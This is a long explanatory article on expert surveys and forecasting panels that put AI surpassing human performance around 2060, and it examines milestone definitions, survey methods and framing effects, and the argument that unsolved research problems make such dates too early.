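# Forecasts that AI will surpass human intelligence by around 2060, and the argument from unsolved research problems

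## What the forecasts predict and how the research bottleneck argument runs

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when artificial intelligence (AI) would outperform people at every task. On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years, or by 2061. The results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and many press reports repeated the forecast, including Sandle's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* (Digital Journal, 2017).

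The BBC, New Scientist and The Economist also covered the survey. Altmetric, a company that counts mentions of research papers, ranked it 16th among the most discussed articles of 2017, according to the summary of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Critics immediately objected that machines still lack abilities nobody knows how to build, and they have made the same objection to later forecasts. This is the research bottleneck argument, which holds that surpassing humans requires solving research problems that more computing power and data will not solve, so forecasts that give a date either put it too early or lack grounds. The forecasters were not all predicting the same thing, and whether the argument succeeds depends partly on what they were predicting.

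### The milestones

The survey's main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account from the organisation behind the survey, adds that respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A task therefore counts once machines could do it, even if law or habit keeps people in the job.

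The definition also requires machines to do the work "more cheaply" than people, so a machine that does a task well at a thousand times the human wage does not meet it, though its cost may fall quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly from Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

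Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet respondents have put FAOL decades after HLMI each time they were asked. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know why, but they suspect a framing effect, a change in answers caused by wording alone.

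Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it broadly means AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, lists eight related definitions. Language models largely drafted the report, and human researchers checked it. It mainly defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another definition compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and a third is based on whether AI can automate nearly all AI research. "Most" is a much lower bar than the "every" in HLMI, so a forecaster who gives an early date for AGI may be quite sceptical about HLMI.

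Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Genewein and colleagues instead define it as a system more capable than a large organisation of people. AI Impacts asked the 2016 respondents how soon after HLMI there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", and the median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 50% within thirty.

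A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but cannot fold a shirt would not count as HLMI, which covers every task, or as FAOL, which covers every occupation, including shop assistants who fold clothes. It may count as AGI if enough of the economy's valuable work is done at a desk, and it could meet a purely cognitive definition regardless. If it did count as AGI, and robotics took thirty years longer than mathematics, AGI would arrive thirty years before HLMI. Two forecasters whose dates differed by that much could then both be right, because they were predicting different things.

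The mathematical half of the example is close to life. Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They leave progress in general robotics out of their analysis. Researchers in the 2023 survey had expected the opposite order. They gave laundry folding an even chance within ten years, and put the routine, autonomous proving of theorems fit for top journals 22 years away. (A list of striking results does not yet establish "routine", and the survey's wording also required the machine to choose its own theorems.)

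All these definitions concern what AI can do, not how widely people use it or how much it changes the economy. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 does not contradict an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045.

### What "50% by 2060" means

A forecast of this kind is a curve that gives, for each future year *t*, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then, *F(t)* = P(*T* ≤ *t*), where *T* is the unknown year of arrival. The curve starts near zero and rises, and the 50% year is when it reaches one half.

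Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and asked others for the chance they saw by each of three set dates. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 10% after nine years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years. Its width reflects both each respondent's uncertainty and the disagreement among respondents.

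A forecast can give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year without making it likely to arrive in that year. As a simplified example, suppose that in every year from 2016 on, if HLMI has not yet arrived, it has a 1.53% chance of arriving in the next twelve months. The probability that it arrives within *n* years is then 1 − (1 − 0.0153)<sup>*n*</sup>, which gives 13% by 2025 (close to the survey's own figure), 50% by 2061 and 75% by 2106. The chance that it arrives during 2061 itself is under 1%.

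A person who gives a 50% chance by 2060 thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as to happen later or never. Arrival in 2040 or 2090 would not prove that person wrong. Sandle's headline left out the odds, but his first sentence gave them. MIT Technology Review's *Experts Predict When Artificial Intelligence Will Exceed Human Performance* similarly says that trucking "will be computerized long before surgery", which presents an expected order as certain.

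In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume, when forecasting HLMI, that science would continue without major disruption. Those forecasts therefore don't account for the possibility that a war or a collapse in funding could delay AI by twenty years.

### The research bottleneck argument

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Yet another misguided prediction about AI*, posted on a Utrecht University blog on 6 June 2017, is an early objection to such forecasts. It treats it as obvious that computers of the present kind will never write good poems, do philosophy, show compassion or understand mathematics. The post offers no test for any of these abilities, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against its claim. Later critics have named narrower and more technical obstacles.

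1. Surpassing humans requires certain abilities, such as learning from a few examples or continuing to learn after training.
2. Present methods lack those abilities.
3. Scaling, meaning more computing power and more data, will not supply them.
4. The missing ideas come slowly, or at times nobody can predict.
5. Forecasts that date the milestone are therefore too early.

The claim about present methods is the easiest to document. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) points out that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, need vast amounts of data to match people at single tasks, while people learn from a few examples. It reports one explanation, that the brain forms compact abstractions by default, whereas a language model stores a huge collection of special cases tied to their contexts.

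Critics often overlook the question of whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires data-efficient learning. HLMI is defined by performance and cost, so a machine that learns inefficiently still qualifies if it ends up better and cheaper than human workers. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol despite needing far more practice. AI Impacts estimated in 2016 that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his career. Poor data efficiency is an obstacle only for tasks where a hundred million attempts are impossible or too expensive.

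The same doubt applies to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), a self-published monograph. Kriuk argues that, to serve as a bridge to general intelligence, a system must cover many tasks, adapt without a human retuning it, and be able to change its own structure. In his view, scale has brought great success on coverage, partial success on unaided adaptation and almost none on structure, because a large language model given a problem better suited to a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no rules) "does not become a decision tree". That is true, but a model that solves the problem anyway has met the surveys' definition.

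Most of the disagreement is about scaling, a word that can cover research progress as well as hardware and spending. Genewein and colleagues split the yearly growth in effective compute into cheaper hardware (about 1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). Together these give 11.25, which they round down to tenfold. The gains in algorithmic efficiency come from research, mostly through many small improvements. A critic who says that hardware and money alone will fail is therefore addressing only the part of the trend that grows 3.75-fold a year, while many forecasters extrapolate the whole trend. To rebut those forecasts, the critic has to show that the missing ideas are different in kind from the small improvements that keep arriving.

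Researchers have been unsure how much ideas matter compared with hardware. AI Impacts asked the 2016 respondents to imagine that conceptual insights had come half as often over the previous decade, and the median answer was that there would have been 50% less progress. The median was the same for a comparable slowdown in the fall of hardware prices. In 2023, respondents ranked cheap computing first among five inputs and algorithms among the least important. Neither result deserves much weight, because only about 60 people answered each 2016 question, and so many 2023 respondents answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misread the question.

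Both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so Sarma and colleagues say it would help settle the dispute to see how models from training runs of $10 billion or more handle unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long chains of steps. Steady gains on these tasks would favour scaling, while a plateau despite far more compute would favour the critics. The researchers also describe a stronger form of the critics' view, in which present systems cannot invent the designs that would replace them, so people would have to find the new ideas unaided.

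The fourth premise combines two claims, that new ideas come slowly and that they come unpredictably. Slow progress would delay the milestone, but unpredictability alone cannot show that a predicted date is too early, because a new idea might turn up next year.

### Three conclusions to draw from it

The most common conclusion is that the whole forecast should shift later, so that the year by which AI has a 50% chance of surpassing human intelligence moves from 2061 to, say, 2080. The size of the shift depends on how long comparable problems stayed open once researchers had named them, and on whether forecasters tended to predict their solutions too early. It also depends on whether the original forecast already accounted for the obstacle, because if it did, the correction counts it twice.

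Many people who accept the argument still expect AGI before 2060. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp that thinks deep learning, the present approach, needs new ideas as well as scale. The more hopeful members of this camp expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and the sceptics expect it in the 2050s or later. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks language models of the present kind cannot reach human-level intelligence. He said in 2024 that reaching it would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. AGI is an easier target than HLMI, so these dates do not translate directly into dates for HLMI. Still, this form of the argument is a stronger objection to forecasts for the late 2020s than to the 2017 headline forecast.

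A more modest conclusion is that the date is less certain. This flattens the probability curve but may not move its 50% year. If the midpoint stays fixed, a flatter curve raises the chance of arrival after 2100 but also the chance of arrival in the next few years, which critics seldom mention. The relevant evidence is how far past forecasts of single AI milestones missed in both directions, and how much past obstacles varied in how long they lasted. Genewein and colleagues add that when growth is exponential, small uncertainty about its rate becomes enormous uncertainty about the outcome, and the median may then be of little use for making decisions.

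Some critics go further and argue, with some reason, that no date is warranted. AGI has not happened, so no forecaster has a track record on it. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed forecasts. They also raise the possibility that the field has yet to agree on what its questions are, in which case more data might not settle the dispute. The best available check is whether forecasters beat a simple rule of thumb on AI milestones whose forecast dates have passed, although skill at short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to a vague one decades away. Critics who say that no date is warranted cannot consistently call AGI very unlikely within ten years or say that it will never happen, because both claims are forecasts.

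Defenders of the forecasts have four main replies. First, forecasters may already have allowed for the obstacles, since a forecast that puts half its probability after 2061 leaves decades to solve them, and Grace and colleagues argued in 2017 that research progress is often regular over the long run even when single breakthroughs are not. Second, scaling up models overcame some past obstacles. Even Kriuk grants that larger models learned to write passable code and pick up tasks from a few examples, which people had once thought impossible without new designs. Third, the compute, researchers and funding devoted to research have grown to what Genewein and colleagues call historically unprecedented levels, so new ideas may come faster than they used to. Fourth, AI systems may come to do much of the research themselves, in which case the pace of past human discoveries would be a poor guide to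 future ones.

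## The surveys of AI researchers that gave 2060, and the repeats that moved the date

The forecast in the 2017 headlines came from a twelve-minute online questionnaire. Grace and colleagues sent it to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and offered to pay participants. The invitation did not mention the topic, so people with strong views about the future of AI had no special reason to reply. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, they received 352 responses, a response rate of 21%.

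The 2061 date came from respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A smaller group, asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), gave a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years, or by 2138. The survey thus produced two dates for what sounds like nearly the same event, and the headlines used the earlier one.

Respondents also disagreed by region. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected the same chance within 74 years. The gap was wider between the two countries with the most respondents, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. But the same groups almost agreed about truck driving, which both expected machines to take over in a little more than ten years.

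Seniority and citation counts, by contrast, had no detectable relationship to the dates researchers gave. If the forecasts rested on technical knowledge of what AI still lacks, one might expect leading researchers to answer differently from newcomers. The country where a researcher went to university predicted the answers far better, though it has no obvious bearing on how hard the remaining problems are.

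### How three answers per person became one date

The survey team fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the curves to get its date. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, and the team chose the pair that brought each curve closest to the respondent's answers.

Three invented respondents illustrate the effect. Ana expects HLMI soon, Carla thinks it is far off, and Ben is in between. Their answers happen to fit gamma curves of shape 2, for which the chance of arrival within *t* years is 1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*)e<sup>−*t*/*θ*</sup>. With the scale *θ* set to 8.9 years for Ana, 26.8 for Ben and 89.4 for Carla, each curve is within about one percentage point of all three of that respondent's answers.

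| | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance | Chance within 42 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 15 | 35 | 95% |
| Ben | 15 | 45 | 105 | 46% |
| Carla | 50 | 150 | 350 | 8% |
| Average of the three curves | 9 | 42 | about 220 | 50% |

The bottom row is the average of the three people's chances for each year. After 42 years, those chances are 95%, 46% and 8%, which average 50%, so the group's 50% year is 42 years away. Averaging the three people's 50% years would instead give 70 years.

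Now suppose Carla decides that HLMI will never arrive. Her curve drops to zero everywhere, but the group's 50% point moves only from 42 to 48 years. An average of the individual years would become infinite. The survey team's method is therefore robust to extreme answers, but its result also depends little on how sceptical the sceptics are.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers to the 2023 repeat of the survey. The median respondent gave 20 years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, but the mean answer was 1,310 years because a few people wrote enormous numbers. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean about 457,000. Grace and colleagues had entered "never" as 100 million years.

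When curves are averaged, a few confident people can supply most of the group's early probability. The invented group reaches a 10% chance after nine years, with almost all of that probability coming from Ana. Ben doesn't reach 10% until year 15, and Carla until year 50. The 10% chance by 2025 in the 2016 survey may likewise have come largely from a confident minority, so it does not show that the typical researcher saw a one-in-ten chance by then.

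The method of combining answers made less difference to the date for a 50% chance. The median among the 2016 respondents was 2057, four years before the date from the averaged curve. The forecast of about 2060 was also not limited to machine-learning researchers. The computer scientist Toby Walsh asked other specialists an almost identical question in 2017, and the median answers were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

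### The same question asked two ways

Half the respondents gave years for set chances (the fixed-probabilities framing) and half gave chances for set years (the fixed-years framing). The two framings elicit different points on the same curve. If Ben had received fixed years, the answers consistent with his curve would be a 5% chance within ten years, 24% within 25 and 56% within 50.

Real respondents were not that consistent. The 2023 survey randomly split its sample in half. The combined answers of those who supplied years gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years after the survey. For those who supplied chances, the date was 2057, or 34 years after.

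The raw answers show the same thing without any curve-fitting. People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years, while people asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%.

Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two groups, and neither group gave that date. A change of wording that should not matter moved the date by 17 years, and Grace and colleagues count such swings as evidence that the forecasts are unreliable. The fixed-years framing also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

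The 2023 survey also used a third method, which didn't ask for a forecast. Respondents estimated how far their own research area had come towards human level since they started working in it. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the same pace would take it the rest of the way in another 20. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 from the direct question. This calculation assumes a steady pace, so it leaves out both the acceleration that most respondents reported and any obstacle that might stop progress before human level.

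### Tasks against occupations

Whether the surveys ask about tasks or occupations has changed the date much more than whether they ask for years or probabilities. The year given for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was later than the year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. On a plain reading of the definitions, FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

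Grace and colleagues offer several possible causes without choosing among them. Only the HLMI group was instructed to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so some of the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or collapses. Others may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility.

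Another possible explanation bears directly on the research bottleneck argument. Before the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents had to date the automation of four jobs and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. In 2023 they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts, entertainment and media (39).

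People who answered about HLMI were not asked to think of a hard case first. If doing so is what pushed the FAOL date decades later, the HLMI forecasts probably leave out obstacles that respondents would have recognised on reflection, and critics would have a case for a later date. The surveys cannot show whether this explains the gap, because the FAOL group also read a different definition. A cleaner test would ask two random groups the HLMI question and have only one of them name the hardest task beforehand.

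The FAOL date of 2116, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, should not simply replace the HLMI date either, because it falls between two groups of respondents and hardly anyone holds it. When Adamczewski plotted the chances that respondents' curves gave to full automation by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty.

### How the date moved

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, and their median respondent gave machine intelligence an even chance by 2040. They asked about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues started from that wording in 2016 but made it much stricter, asking about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because the question changed, the later date in the 2016 survey doesn't show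 that researchers lost confidence as deep learning took off.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers again in 2019. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 took part, and the 50% year was 2060. They too had changed the definition, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* warns against comparing much of their survey directly with the others.

AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions four times, so its own surveys make the better series.

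| Survey | Researchers contacted | Responses | 50% year, HLMI | 50% year, FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

Some of these figures differ slightly between publications, though much less than they differ with wording. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date as 2059, then changed its code and data cleaning and got 2060. The 2016 survey's estimate for full automation was originally reported as 122 years, which gives 2138, but the later papers give 2136.

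Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date barely changed, while the 10% year moved from 2025 to 2029. The HLMI date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The survey team had also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, which could have shifted the date by itself, but the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample. The shift also appeared in both framings of the question, and even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022.

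Expectations for particular abilities changed much less. Across the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Some difference is natural because distant dates have more room to move. Still, the respondents seem to have revised their general sense of how fast the field was progressing, rather than decided that several missing abilities had been achieved. That is hard to reconcile with a forecast based on specific obstacles.

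The latest round took place in December 2024, but the results were not published until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news outlet, reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098. The analysis covers 1,580 of the 2,052 respondents, because the survey team excluded people it had invited by mistake. The answers predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

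Over eight years the expected wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18, although forecasts of human-level AI have a reputation for staying a fixed distance ahead. The date has changed three times, once by only a single year, which is weak evidence that researchers keep underestimating progress or that the next survey will give an earlier date again. An earlier forecast is also only a change of opinion, which later events may or may not bear out.

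### Why one analyst gets 2073

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and got a 50% year of 2073, 26 years later than the published date for HLMI. He made four changes to how the survey team had analysed and presented the answers, and he rates his confidence in each change.

He is most confident ("very high") that any summary should show how much researchers disagree. On his figures, the middle half of respondents' estimates of the chance of automation by 2048 ran from 1% to 60%. The respondents seem not to have noticed how divided they were. When the survey team asked some of them how much they differed from the typical AI researcher on the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

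Adamczewski is also highly confident in his decision to replace the gamma curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's answers exactly, but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski instead used curves that pass through every point, which made almost no difference to the group forecast because most of the original fits were adequate.

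He is only moderately confident about pooling the answers on tasks and occupations with equal weight. He argues that the two questions describe the same event in different words, as do the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, which the survey team already pools. He also worries about selective quotation. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 results, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both that and the later date, and 13 gave neither.

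He has "very low" confidence in his choice to take the median of the individual curves instead of their mean. He says the mean is also a reasonable option, and that he picked the median largely for convenience, since it gives the same result whether one combines years or chances. In the invented example, the median is Ben's curve, so the group's forecast reaches a 50% chance after 45 years whether Carla answers "150 years" or "never". Using the median narrows the forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, compared with 2031 and 2110 in the original HLMI analysis.

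Most of the 26-year difference probably comes from pooling the answers about tasks and occupations. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps the two apart, his methods give nearly the same 50% years as the originals. The 2073 date thus depends mainly on pooling, which he only moderately trusts. Someone who thinks the FAOL respondents misread the question as one about adoption should leave them out and keep 2047, while someone who thinks they gave the obstacles more thought could reasonably prefer a date later than 2073.

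Adamczewski would rather nobody quoted a single year. He suggests saying that researchers consider full automation unlikely by 2048 (20%) and probable by 2103 (80%). This is a better summary than "by 2060" because readers can't mistake it for a fixed date.

### Whether respondents had the obstacles in mind

No survey in the series includes a direct question about whether respondents had allowed for unsolved problems when they gave a date. The closest questions are about what has driven progress so far.

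When the 2023 respondents imagined the previous decade with half as much of one input to AI progress, they ranked researcher effort and algorithms lowest, below cheap computing, but rated all five inputs, including training data and funding, as substantial. Grace and colleagues took the fairly even spread as evidence against the common view that cheap computing dominates.

The researchers put their own ideas near the bottom of the list, which at face value counts against the research bottleneck argument. But the question was about the past, so someone can believe that hardware drove most of the progress from 2013 to 2023 and that missing ideas will hold the field back from now on. The inputs also overlap, since funding pays for researchers and researchers produce the algorithms, so halving one would affect the others.

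In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. The Romanian site Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about the greatest risk of AI"). Cybernews asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This is a lower standard than HLMI.

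Of these researchers, 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought present methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. Yet 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five, for a total of 66%. Since 66% and 52.4% add up to about 118%, at least 18% of the respondents must have said both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it already exists or will arrive within five years.

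A sample of 103 is too small to show how common this combination is among AI researchers, but it does show that some of them accept the main premise of the bottleneck argument and reject its conclusion. They think a breakthrough is necessary and expect it soon. Their forecasts already account for the need for a breakthrough, so a critic who disputes their date has to argue about how long breakthroughs take.

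### Who answered and who did not

The response rate has fallen in every round, from 21% to 10%. A low rate can bias the results if the people who ignored the invitation think differently from those who accepted it. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers are not much concerned about the technology's risks, so they may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently.

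Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A 2025 survey of AI researchers that recruited in a similar way had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that her rate is normal for a survey of this kind, but the 85% or 90% who didn't respond may still hold different views from those who did.

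Her evidence about who took part is more useful. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at what they read. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. When AI Impacts later let people explain why they had declined, only 12 did, and two of them expressed disapproval of such research.

Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, people who had studied in Asia 84% as likely, and authors with more than 1,000 citations 69% as likely, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In 2016, however, HLMI forecasts did not differ by citation count.

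People who studied in Asia expect HLMI sooner and were underrepresented among respondents, which biases the date slightly late. By 2023 the regional gap had narrowed to 11 years. If they made up 40% of respondents and replied at 84% of the average rate, they would have been about 48% of the people contacted. Weighting their answers at 48% would move the group's date roughly one year earlier. The question's wording has a much larger effect than any imbalance of this kind.

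Respondents' opinions are harder to check for bias than their demographics. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so it is unlikely that enthusiasts or campaigners dominated the sample. The other respondents had given the question only limited thought, which may help explain why small changes in wording moved their answers so far.

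The surveys also include few responses from the companies that build the most advanced systems. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in universities and 21% in industry, with some in both. Portfolio reports that the survey team believes staff of frontier AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

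Their absence may matter, since they see unpublished models and may hold different views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that AI would bring explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure the gap in years, but they suggest that surveying more company staff would produce an earlier date.

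If frontier researchers are a small part of the field, including them in proportion would hardly change an average over thousands of people. Giving them extra weight makes sense only if they know something the others do not, for example that a problem academics still consider open has already been solved in private. Their optimism has other possible sources. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to join a company trying to build it, and once there they have a financial interest in its success. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI researchers in general, since people who choose the field may be unusually hopeful about it.

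## What forecasting panels, prediction platforms and the general public expect

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, forecasting projects question the same people repeatedly, ask them to explain their answers in writing, and score those answers once the outcomes are known.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and planned to run it for three years. After three rounds, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. It also included 60 superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, and 1,400 members of the public, weighted to match the US population.

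Panelists receive new questions each month, with definitions and often a current figure as a starting point. They usually give a range instead of a single number, such as the years by which they see a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of an event. The institute then reports each group's median answer.

Forecasts varied widely around the medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of this variation came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers and half from disagreement among them. Profession explained little of the disagreement. In pairwise comparisons of the expert groups, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. This somewhat eases the concern that surveys of academics miss what people in industry know, although only 20 of the panelists worked at the five leading AI companies.

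### AGI by 2050, if it comes this century

The panel answered a two-part question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists first gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median chance was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

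The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the results describes the standard more strictly, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

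The panel's definition of AGI is harder to meet in some ways and easier in others than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires AI to do every task, including physical ones, for less than the cost of human labour. An AI system that could do any desk job superbly, but at three times the human wage, could qualify as AGI under the panel's definition without being HLMI.

The 2050 date also leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% accounts for that chance.

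| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2058. This is approximate because the median expert on one part of the question may not be the median expert on the other. Still, "AGI by 2050" overstates the panel's confidence, and the panel's overall 50% year is close to the 2061 date that made headlines in 2017. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047.

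Both dates are also forecasts of when the panel will agree that the technology has arrived. That could be some years after it does, if a sceptical majority holds out, or too early, if an impressive product persuades people. The institute planned only three years of surveys, so there may be no panel to vote in 2050, and respondents had to imagine one.

### A share of votes reported as a chance

An earlier panel question shows how much trouble this sort of wording can cause. In the first round, panelists read long descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute then asked them to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

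On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid one. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose forecasters are asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. A forecaster who puts the chance of an eruption slightly above 50% should answer about 100%, and one who puts it slightly below 50% should answer about 0%, even though both think the chance is close to 50%.

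The blogger titotal gives a numerical example in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. The panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens and a 20% chance if it does not. The overall chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%, well above the panelist's 23% estimate.

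The same arithmetic can convert a predicted share of votes into a probability. If a panelist expects 90% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise, a predicted share of 23% implies only a 4% chance of rapid progress. If the panelist expects just 5% to choose it wrongly, the same share implies a 21% chance. Readers therefore cannot infer what experts believed about rapid progress from the published 23% without also knowing how much the experts trusted one another's judgement.

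Some panelists may also have misread the question. One superforecaster said he had, and titotal suspects others did too, because the scenarios ran to more than three pages with no reminder of the question afterward.

By 2 December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress was rapid. It also corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, as comments on it confirm. Copies with the old wording are still online.

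The institute asked about votes because people in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, and no one can score the forecasts without an agreed outcome. Titotal accepts this but would also have asked panelists directly how likely each scenario was. Both sides agree that the error affected one of the 18 questions and did not invalidate the report.

Bouchard's other objection, which is harder to fix with an edit, is that panelists had no option for little or no progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. This could have led panelists to treat substantial progress as the minimum. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true.

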